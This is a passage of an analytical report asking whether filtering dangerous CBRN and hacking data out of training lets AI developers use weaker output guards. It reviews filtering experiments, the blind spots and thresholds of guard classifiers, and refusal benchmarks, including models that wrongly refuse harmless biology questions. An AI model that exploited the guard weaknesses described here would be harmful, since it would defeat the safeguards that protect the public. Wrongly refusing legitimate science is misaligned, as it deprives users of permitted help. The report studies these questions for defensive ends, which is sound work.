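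GRAM performed as well as data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with a little further training about as well as filtering did. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help a person do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate.

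Under any such arrangement, any savings on guards would come from the public version, which would handle nearly all the traffic and contain less of the dangerous knowledge. The company could keep its strongest screening for the specialist version, or rely more on checking who uses it.

### How developers combine the two safeguards

Anthropic's current arrangement is nearly the reverse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists them at the same price per token. Vetted organisations using Mythos get more permissive guards than the public gets with Fable, but the model's knowledge is the same for both groups.

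Fable's safeguards seem to have little effect on most scientific work. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by AI agents, and attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

It is unclear whether Anthropic also filtered weapons text from this model's training data. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" but doesn't specify any subject matter. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section for version 5.2.

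Anthropic does adjust its guards to the generator. All its recent frontier models have classifiers for harmful chemical and biological uses. It added broader classifiers to Fable 5 because it was less sure than with earlier models that the model couldn't replace scarce experts in developing new weapons. The weaker Claude Opus model that takes over when these broader classifiers are triggered has narrower guards, which fits the argument for a smaller guard. But as with Sonnet 4, the difference is due to general capability, and Anthropic doesn't attribute it to hazard filtering.

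OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats all three models in the family, including the smallest, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile". The preview version of the card says OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in the training data. Its example is sexual material involving minors, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI filters out dangerous knowledge.

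OpenAI has been more specific about its open-weight models, for which it reused filters for CBRN content. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself. That would make GPT-4o a case of a hosted model with filtered data, but OpenAI has not linked the filtering to a weaker guard. The Chinese developer Moonshot also has a filtered model. (See "How much dangerous capability filtering removes".)

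No developer seems to have said publicly that filtering let it relax a guard. This is only weak evidence that none has. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright.

A participant in the discussion of Wei's statement described the closest thing to an attempt. This person claims that Anthropic filtered some CBRN text from Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to bring the model below the level at which Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections, and could not establish that it had succeeded. If the account is right, filtering did not remove the need for a special guard in that case, but Anthropic was not testing whether a smaller guard would have been enough.

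## How much dangerous capability filtering removes

The argument for a less capable guard holds only if filtering out hazardous data leaves the generator able to produce little more than crude output. Researchers have tested this mainly on small models, with results ranging from a slightly lower benchmark score to performance no better than guessing. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published a similar comparison for a very large commercial model, which kept most of the skill the company tried to reduce.

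### A one-third reduction in Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of generators, one on the full data and the other on data without the CBRN text. They topped up the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. They give the models' size only as "medium". The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, each with a margin of error of 0.4 points.

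The team describes this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% relative reduction. Guessing alone scores 25%, so they compared only the parts of the two scores above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered generator's advantage over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered one's. Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but the remaining numbers are small, so small errors in either score affect the comparison more. If those errors are independent, the reduction could plausibly be from 28% to 39%.

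The unfiltered generator also had little knowledge to lose. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means about 8%. We can't tell from this experiment how much the same filter would remove from a model that knew most of the answers.

This filter could probably achieve more than 33%, because that figure comes from a threshold at which filtering caused no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. A stricter threshold would have removed more text.

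### Near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect. They trained generators with 6.9 billion weights in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mix with more instructional and specialist material. Their strictest filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the second stage, slightly more than in the first. A milder version used the same filter in the first stage but added a classifier in the second to keep harmless documents the filter would have removed, so it removed only 4.96% there. The unfiltered generator scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

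The team used ordinary multiple-choice questions and cloze questions, which never show the model the answer options together. To score a cloze question, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and checked whether the correct answer ranked highest. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze questions.

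Filtering lowered scores on the multiple-choice measure, but by less than circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous text. The team saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

Several differences could explain why this filter did so much better than Anthropic's. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and their unfiltered model had more knowledge to begin with. Their filter also closely matched their test, because they built its list of terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of what a model should unlearn. A filter built this way will probably look more effective on WMDP than it would on dangerous material that nobody had thought to collect. The team acknowledges that it used the benchmark as its target and did not try to settle which biology content is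 acceptable.

### Filtering single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the researchers couldn't afford models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version, the generator could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced those tokens, so the generator could not read them either.

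The researchers measured the effect as a "compute slowdown", which is how many times more computing it took to train a filtered model than an unfiltered model that predicts medical articles equally badly. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with blanks gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold.

The underlying difference in prediction is smaller than these figures suggest, because prediction improves slowly as computing grows. Suppose the prediction error is *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *a* is a constant, *C* is the amount of computing, and *b* is 0.05, a value invented for this example. Cutting *C* by a factor of 7,000 then raises the error by about 56%, and cutting it by a factor of 30 raises it by about 19%. The 7,000-fold figure also probably extrapolates the trend below the smallest unfiltered model, since the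 training runs covered only about a 100-fold range of computing.

The same researchers had the largest models answer common health questions and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. This test is more relevant to an output guard than a prediction score. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct according to the main text, and up to twenty times according to a caption. Some answers repeated the same few words. Others were fluent but false, such as one that named cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. At this size, filtering left mostly useless output, although a model with 1.8 billion weights gives poor medical advice even without filtering.

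The filtered models kept some coarse knowledge of medicine. Simple classifiers trained on their internal states could separate medical text from other text almost as well as classifiers trained on the unfiltered model's, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, an activation probe on a filtered generator might detect that an exchange concerns virology but have trouble separating the dangerous parts of virology from the rest.

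### What labelling errors cost

The slowdown depends heavily on how accurately the classifier marks the text. The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. To see what further mistakes would do, the researchers flipped its labels at random. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

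With *a* = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were poor. A slightly worse classifier may therefore give a much smaller slowdown.

A real filter's mistakes may do more damage than random ones, because they are likely to cluster. A classifier might recognise almost every English textbook on a subject and miss a forum that discusses it in another language or in slang. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the many languages of internet text among the reasons filtering at scale is hard. It adds that a developer may discover that a filter is faulty only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

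One remedy is to lower the threshold so that even a poor classifier catches nearly all the dangerous text. This worked fairly well in the token experiments because larger models could relearn most of the harmless material from what was left, but the stricter filters also made the models worse at everything else. A similar trade-off led Jerry Wei to favour classifiers over filtering.

### Removable modules

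Tests of GRAM, the method that puts each sensitive subject in its own removable group of neurons, also give some evidence about how the effects of filtering change as models grow. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic first tried the method on children's stories sorted by topic, then on a mix of web text, code and scientific papers. The four subjects in the second test were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language.

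The gap between models with and without a group widened as the models grew. Because GRAM matched filtering at every size, this supports the token experiments' finding that filtering removes relatively more capability from larger models. It doesn't show whether the same is true for written answers or practical tasks.

### Why a low score doesn't fix the ceiling

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a generator's capability ceiling can be far above it. For example, a filtered generator that knows 40 answers on a test of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest would score about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing alone. But if the filter missed a thorough manual on one technique, all 40 answers might concern that technique, and an attacker who asked about it would get expert help.

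Multiple-choice tests can also miss differences that show up in written answers. In the medical experiments, document filtering and token filtering both brought the models to around chance on two medical exams, but document filtering reduced the quality of their written answers much less than token filtering did. A developer who looked only at the exams might have concluded that both filters had removed almost all of the models' medical knowledge.

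Scores can also rise without any gain in real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to confuse them further, but the models' scores on the dangerous questions often went up. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test.

Chance-level results are still useful evidence, because a model that can't pick the right answer out of four is unlikely to state it unprompted, at least on that question. But O'Brien and colleagues tested models they had not trained to hold conversations or use tools, and they note that attempts to draw out hidden knowledge give only a lower bound on what a model might do. To estimate the upper limit, a developer would need experts to grade long answers on many topics from a model performing as well as it can.

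### What Kimi K3.1 Pro can still do

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. During development, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

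Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the removals. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model gets the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the previous model and for a competitor's model.

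| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The new training raised the score over Kimi K3 by 57.2 points without the removals and by 47.7 points with them, so the removals prevented about a sixth of the gain. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can usually choose another target.

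The effect on a guard would be small. In the earlier worked example, filtering cut the share of useful answers by a factor of ten, which allowed a miss rate ten times higher. Here the share falls only from 90.5% to 81%. If real attempts followed the same pattern, an operator that accepted a 1% miss rate for the unfiltered version could accept about 1.1% for the released one.

The capability that remains after filtering is still sophisticated. A layperson can find a public notice that a program has a flaw, but turning the flaw into a working attack on well-defended software takes a specialist. Even Kimi K3, which is much weaker than K3.1 Pro, was beyond lay level. When the British and American government AI testing institutes had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The most capable American models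 averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 failed the hardest levels of a separate exploit test. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not aim to make the model harmless. The removals may have met the stated aim, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. Reducing the model to crude output would have been much harder.

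This was also only partial hazard filtering, because the removals came after the original pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so any security knowledge K3 had already learned was still there. A model trained from scratch on filtered data might have lost more, but we can't tell how much from Moonshot's result.

### Why skills may survive better than facts

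The contrast between biology and hacking probably comes partly from how a model learns each. A fact such as which mutation appeared in a particular experiment may be in only a few papers, and if the filter catches those, the model has no other source. Attacking software relies largely on abilities that any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, predicting what a program will do with an unusual input, and working out why an attempt failed. A model learns these from millions of harmless documents and practice tasks.

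Filtering also removes less capability when a model can test its attempts. A model attacking a program can run its code, see that it failed and try something else, so it can make up for some missing knowledge by experiment. A chatbot giving advice about a laboratory procedure usually can't run the procedure. Filtering would become less effective in biology if models gained access to good simulations or automated laboratories.

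The tests differ in a similar way. WMDP asks a model to recall facts and gives it no material to work from, while Moonshot's exploit test supplies the source code and a hint. A filter that works well on memory could therefore look impressive on WMDP and weak on a test like Moonshot's, even within one subject. A fairer comparison would give a filtered biology model the relevant papers and ask it to plan and troubleshoot an experiment. (See "When the filtered model regains the knowledge".)

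GRAM's results loosely fit this explanation. Cybersecurity was one of its four subjects, and removing the cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting text about that subject. A model could predict such text badly because it lacks the field's vocabulary and famous examples, yet keep most of the programming ability that an attack requires.

Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier studies that filtering can work for whole scientific or engineering fields but works less well for very narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as offensive cybersecurity is to defensive cybersecurity. The weaker results on narrow topics are a concern for biology too. A developer that removes only the most dangerous techniques, to spare ordinary research, may leave enough related material for the model to do without what was removed.

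The evidence for the distinction is still limited. The Kimi comparison differs from the biology experiments in model size, the stage at which the developer removed the data and the kind of test, as well as in subject. Any of these could account for part of the difference in results. To isolate the effect of the subject, someone would have to filter biology and hacking out of the same model's pretraining data and test both with practical tasks.

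### Whether stronger models can infer what was removed

A capable generator might work out dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge that the filter left in. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models combined information scattered across their training data into general conclusions that no single document stated. They leave open whether unsafe capabilities could arise this way from data that a realistic filter had approved.

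A model could also learn from the few passages that a filter misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from short stretches of French in its English training documents. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the same number of missed passages.

Filtered models can get better at the filtered subject as they grow, even while they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. The slowdown in the token experiments and the gap in GRAM both grew with model size, but both measures compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and unfiltered models learn the subject quickly as they grow.

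Suppose that training with 100 times as much computing raises the slowdown from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. The larger filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the smaller filtered model's computing, up from a hundredth for the smaller model. Filtering has become more effective in relative terms, but the larger filtered model is still more capable in the filtered subject than the smaller one. These figures are invented, but the pattern is consistent with the researchers' finding that filtered models kept improving on medical text as they grew, though at a slower rate.

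How expert the guard must be depends on the absolute capability of the filtered model. If the capability ceiling of filtered models rises with each generation, a guard that was expert enough for one generation may not be for the next, even if the filter works as well as before. The largest generators in these experiments had fewer than 7 billion weights, and the paper reporting the token experiments raises the possibility that the trend reverses in much larger models.

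They also give a reason why inference might be less of a problem than memory. A generator that remembers a dangerous procedure can state it in a few lines, but one that has to derive it will probably need to reason at length first. A guard that reads this reasoning has much more text in which to detect the danger. This would help only if the guard sees the reasoning as well as the final answer, and if the model writes down the important steps.

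### Claude Opus 4 and other production models

Much of this uncertainty would go away if a leading company published the effect of filtering on one of its main models. The discussion of Wei's statement includes the claim that Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4's training data and still could not place the model below the CBRN threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic documents that give some support to both halves of the claim. They list the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 among several documents in which developers mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. They also quote Anthropic's statement, made when it activated its stronger protections, that it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make CBRN weapons.

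According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. The citation therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic filtered Opus 4 specifically to get it below the threshold. Anthropic's phrase "could not rule out" doesn't show that filtering achieved little, either. It means Anthropic lacked proof that the model was safe, and a filter could have removed a great deal of knowledge without providing that proof.

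Somewhat more direct evidence comes from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues as finding that the filtering applied to these models was ineffective. They think filtering's success may depend on details of how a developer does it, which model cards often leave out. An operator who downloads a model described as "filtered" can't assume from that label that its dangerous answers will be crude, and would have to test the model before choosing a weaker guard.

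## Whether crude dangerous content is easier to recognise than expert content

The second premise of the case for a less capable guard is that crude output is easier to recognise than expert content. This is uncertain even for undisguised text, and disguise complicates the comparison further (see "What disguised requests and answers demand of a guard").

A guard has to detect that an answer concerns a dangerous subject, and then classify the answer itself as dangerous or harmless. Expert vocabulary should make the subject easier to detect, because it is rare in ordinary text. Knowledge of the field should matter more for classifying the answer, since a paper on making vaccines and a paper on making weapons can share most of their terms.

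### How well small classifiers recognise expert text

The scorers developers build for hazard filtering are useful evidence because they mostly process undisguised technical text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the large prompted model and the small fine-tuned one had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.96 and 0.94.

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged). If the two were equal, the large model missed 4% of the harmful documents and the small one missed 6%.

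The researchers made the harmful test documents by having a language model answer WMDP questions, and the harmless ones by having it answer ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. Although their filter was meant for web pages, these plain answers are close to what an output guard reads. On this text, a small fine-tuned classifier was nearly as good as a large prompted one. But the test probably contained few borderline cases, since most exam questions have little to do with weapons.

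The team's second explanation for why adding the large model made its real filter worse is that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. If so, the small model did better because of its training, and a large model with the same training might have outperformed both.

O'Brien and colleagues used a list of terms as their first stage, which is much simpler than a language model. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the dangerous subject and then check that each term was relevant. The list has 6,178 terms, including names of viruses, cell lines and laboratory enzymes.

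This list caught 98% of the dangerous documents in a test set made up mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Its precision was 58%, falling to 44% when the test also included web pages. Given the size of the test set, a precision of 58% means that the list flagged about half of the harmless documents. Matching words was therefore enough to catch nearly all the expert text on this subject, but not to distinguish it reliably from ordinary science.

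The second-stage classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small model called ModernBERT-Large, decided which flagged documents to return to the training data. Compared with removing every flagged document, using this classifier throughout training raised the generator's average score on the two stricter WMDP measures only from 29.9% to 30.5%. The unfiltered generator scored 39.7%. The average on four tests of general ability rose from 55.5% to 57.4%. So the small classifier seems to have returned mostly harmless documents, though these scores measure its accuracy only indirectly.

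### Larger guards are only sometimes better

Most published comparisons of guards cover general harms such as violence and fraud, and many include some disguised requests. These comparisons are still useful for judging how much a guard's size matters.

Within a family of similar guards, larger ones usually do better. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason at length before answering, reports that a larger base model consistently improved detection within a family. It also found that one guard with 8 billion weights beat another built on the same base model, and suggests that the better guard's larger training set may explain this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports only a small gain from a fivefold increase in size. Moving from 0.8 billion to 4 billion weights raised average F1 on harmful requests from 90.9 to 92.1 out of 100.

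A larger guard model is sometimes barely more accurate than a smaller one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 0.556 for the version of Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights and 0.545 for the version with 1 billion. All the models in that comparison did poorly on harmful advice and illicit acts, which the paper attributes to how the categories are defined. If people can't agree on where a category ends, a bigger classifier can't learn a more accurate boundary.

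Across model families, a guard's size doesn't reliably predict how well it performs. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, compared their own very small guard with six larger ones on four sets of model answers. One set, XSTest, mixes harmful questions with safe ones that sound harmful.

| Guard | Weights (billions) | Average F1 on answers | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 82.7 | 74.3 |
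| WildGuard | 7 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 70.8 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 66.5 | 83.0 |

The smallest guard came second on average and the largest came last. However, the smallest guard scored second-worst on XSTest, and its makers list its sensitivity to harmless trigger words as something to fix. A small guard may learn to recognise harmful text quite well and still misclassify safe text that resembles it.

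*Exstill* (2026) is about a computer chip but also tests guards, and its results show why F1 alone can mislead. Two guards with 4 billion weights each had higher F1 scores than Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion, and another guard with 20 billion. But Llama Guard 4 also flagged the smallest share of harmless requests that sound harmful (6.8%), so its low F1 may partly reflect a more lenient threshold rather than a weaker ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

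None of these comparisons sorts dangerous answers by how expert they are, so none shows whether the gap between small and large guards is wider on expert answers than on crude ones, as it should be if the premise is true. No published study seems to have tested this.

### What knowledge of biology adds

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of size, although its classifiers judge requests rather than answers. The researchers fine-tuned small classifiers on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 to design harmless proteins, then tested them on new requests of both kinds.

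The best classifier has 340 million weights and was trained on biomedical papers before fine-tuning. It caught 98.9% of the toxin requests and blocked 1% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion weights, caught 84.5% and blocked 11.3%, while the 9-billion-weight version of ShieldGemma caught 50.9% and blocked 9.3%. The comparison favours the small classifier, since nobody had trained the two general guards for this task, but a little training on the right subject still made up for a more than twentyfold difference in size.

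The team also used the same 600 examples to train two classifiers that had never specialised in biomedicine. The one with 110 million weights caught 97.8% of the toxin requests and the one with 340 million caught 97.5%, so extra size did not help. Both caught dangerous requests almost as well as the biomedical classifier.

The classifiers differed mainly on harmless biology unlike their training examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.0% on a set of biology exam questions with no classifier and 93.2% with the biomedical classifier in front of it. With the general classifier of the same size, it scored 55.5% because the classifier blocked so many of the questions. Knowledge of biology greatly reduced how much ordinary biology the classifier blocked, but barely changed how many dangerous requests it caught.

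Reading alone is not enough to recognise some dangerous expert content. Quan and colleagues asked 32 language models to design toxin-like proteins, then used software to predict whether the resulting sequences were plausible and toxic. When language models judged the same output as text, the best one identified only 17.5% of the sequences that the software had flagged. Filtering could help a guard avoid this problem if it left the generator unable to write plausible sequences. This is probably the clearest case for the premise, but it applies to a specialised kind of output and relies on software predictions rather than laboratory tests.

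### Reusing the data filter as a guard

A developer can't remove expert material from the training data without a classifier that recognises it. So before the generator exists, a developer who filters already has some of the expertise that a strong guard needs. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, this expertise came from papers that the makers of WMDP had sorted and from documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. By O'Brien and colleagues' figures, having language models write and label examples took about two-thirds of the computing for their most compute-intensive filter, and training ModernBERT took about 2%. A developer could train a guard on the same labelled examples with little extra computing.

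Anthropic has already used one method both to filter training data and to guard outputs. The small scorer that Chen and colleagues chose for filtering is a version of the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built as guards. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for gpt-oss, which shows that a filter can carry over from one model to another. But OpenAI applied the filters to training data both times, and a study found the gpt-oss filtering ineffective, so a reused filter may not work well.

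*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of dangerous content that a filter and a guard could share. Its benchmark of biology questions includes a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which the paper recommends removing from pretraining data and refusing to discuss with nearly all users. A second set, on research with notable potential for misuse, would be open to verified scientists.

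Reusing the filter or the labelled examples weakens one part of the case for a less capable guard. The developer already has the expertise, so it saves little by making the guard less knowledgeable. Any substantial saving would have to come from making the guard smaller. A hosting provider that downloads a filtered generator may not have the filter or the labelled examples, so the same may not be true for it.

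A filter also needs adjustment before it can serve as a guard. O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if ModernBERT gave any part of it a score above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the second training stage. Losing harmless documents does little damage when a developer can replace them with similar ones, but a guard that blocked 5% of all answers would make the product much worse. Even with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed about 2% of the same documents, and a guard that blocked ordinary answers at that rate would still block far too many.

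The more serious problem is that a guard built from the filter would have the same blind spots. Suppose the filter misses most documents about one technique because they use unfamiliar terms. The generator learns the technique from those documents and may use the same terms in its answers, so the guard will probably miss the answers too. The guard would then provide the least protection against the knowledge the filter failed to remove. Training the guard on additional examples, especially dangerous answers written by the filtered generator, should reduce this overlap.

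### Crude answers and textbook material

Filtering could also make it harder for the guard to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, because it leaves the model with cruder answers. Expert instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, but a crude answer is mostly information that students, journalists and worried parents also read, such as what a pathogen does or why a chemical is toxic. In the lock-picking example, few innocent people would need a page of measurements for defeating one brand of lock, but advice to try the back door could help a burglar or someone who has lost their keys.

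Crude output is often dangerous because of the user's purpose. An exchange classifier can detect that purpose in the request if the user states it openly, but an output guard, which doesn't read the request, can't. So if filtering leaves only crude output, the company may need less expertise about weapons but more information about the conversation.

Marshall and colleagues provide some evidence that this boundary is difficult. Their benchmark has 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The second group includes "close-to-boundary" questions, which ask for harmless, general or commonly known information about risky topics. Much of a filtered generator's crude output would probably answer questions like these.

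Of the 52 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous questions, 96.4%, but answered the smallest share of the harmless ones, 76.3%. Its wrong refusals, like those of Claude Opus 4.7, were concentrated in the close-to-boundary topics. The results are for whole models, including any filters their developers run, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty lay with a separate guard.

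The trade-off can change, though. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on harmless questions changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Nearly all its July refusals came from the service through which users reach the model, whereas none did in May. This suggests that Google added or switched on an external filter that caught many more dangerous questions without blocking much harmless biology.

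Danger and difficulty don't always rise together either. A single topic within the most dangerous set accounted for 42–45% of the questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. That concentration looks more like an omission in training than a general inability to recognise expert material. Marshall and colleagues also label each question by the technical skill it implies, so comparing refusals across skill levels would be an easy first test of whether crude content is easier to recognise.

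How much the boundary between dangerous and harmless textbook material matters depends on what the company wants to block. If it allows anything that a layperson can easily find, the guard can let most crude output through and doesn't have to draw that boundary. Sharma and colleagues publish example rules that roughly follow this approach for chemistry, permitting explanations of high-school chemistry and of the properties of household chemicals. But a company that wants to catch crude help for would-be attackers has a harder classification problem than one that blocks only expert instructions.

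### Confident but wrong answers

For a guard without expertise, fluent but false answers, like some the filtered medical models gave, are still as hard to judge as correct expert advice.

The experiments of Quan and colleagues show that a model's willingness to fulfil dangerous requests can far exceed its ability. Ten of the 32 models they tested refused none of the requests for toxin-like proteins. These ten produced a sequence that passed every software check for between 0% and 24.4% of requests, depending on the model. A guard that had to block only the plausible sequences would need to run similar software on each answer, which the team considers too resource-intensive for live use. Their own classifier instead blocks the request, whether or not the model could have fulfilled it.

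An output guard can classify an answer by what it is meant to provide, without determining whether its instructions would work. Sharma and colleagues trained their guard this way, using answers sorted by written categories of content. Such a guard should block correct and incorrect instructions alike, but it still has to distinguish both from legitimate science, which may take as much knowledge as it would if the model's training data had not been filtered.

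Sharma and colleagues say that non-experts need reliably accurate information because they can't check scientific claims themselves, so missing a wrong answer matters less. They also model a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed. If a generator has a chance *p* of giving correct advice on each of *N* independent steps, the chance that all of it is correct is *p*^*N*. In a made-up example with ten steps, an accuracy of 95% on each step gives a chance of about 60%, and an accuracy of 70% gives about 3%.

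This is too optimistic if the attacker can see which step failed and ask again. Someone with training could also spot mistakes and use the rest of the answer. Wrong answers are therefore safest when they go to people with little expertise, who are also the people filtering is best suited to stop.

A filtered model's wrong answers can also distort a company's tests of its guard. Sharma and colleagues grade an answer by how many key details it shares with an unrestricted model's answer. Wrong answers would score low, so fewer attempts would count as successful even if the guard caught no more of them than before. The system would be safer, but the test would not show that its answers were easier to recognise.

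### How rarity raises the standard for a guard

The tests of small classifiers suggest that catching dangerous text is often easier than sparing harmless text that resembles it. The rarity of dangerous exchanges makes this difference much more important. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. Anthropic has reported flag rates of 0.38% and 0.05% for two generations of its classifiers, which would give these totals:

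| | Flag rate of 0.38% | Flag rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 380,000 | 50,000 |
| Dangerous exchanges among them, at most | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged exchanges for each dangerous one | 3,800 | 500 |

Lowering the false-positive rate from the higher figure to the lower one would avoid blocking 330,000 harmless exchanges, while cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% would catch four more dangerous ones. Those four could matter far more, but a company that blocks hundreds of thousands of honest users will be under strong pressure to loosen its guard.

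The two rates don't compare the classifiers fairly because they were measured differently. The first is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations. That increase was only about 19 refusals, so the true figure could easily be 0.2% or 0.6%. The second comes from a month of real traffic in which Cunningham and colleagues recorded what their classifiers would have flagged. When they retested a system of the older type, its rate was 0.073%. On that basis, the newer system would flag 23,000 fewer exchanges out of 100 million.

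Many benchmarks don't test guards at anything like these rates. The larger *HaloGuard 1.0* model averages 92.3% precision and 92.2% recall. If half of the test requests were harmful, these scores would mean it flagged about 7.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag about 7.7 million of the 100 million exchanges. Small and large guards with similar F1 scores could therefore perform very differently at the thresholds a company would have to use.

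A simple model shows how much of a guard's work goes into sparing harmless users. Suppose the guard's scores for harmless exchanges form a bell curve, and its scores for dangerous exchanges form another of the same width, centred on a higher score. Let *d* be the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. To reach a miss rate *m* and a false positive rate *f*, the guard needs

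*d* = *z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(1 − *f*)

where *z*(*q*) is the number of standard deviations above the centre that leaves a share *q* of the curve below it. Catching 95% of dangerous exchanges contributes 1.64 to the required distance. Keeping false positives to 0.05% contributes 3.29, twice as much.

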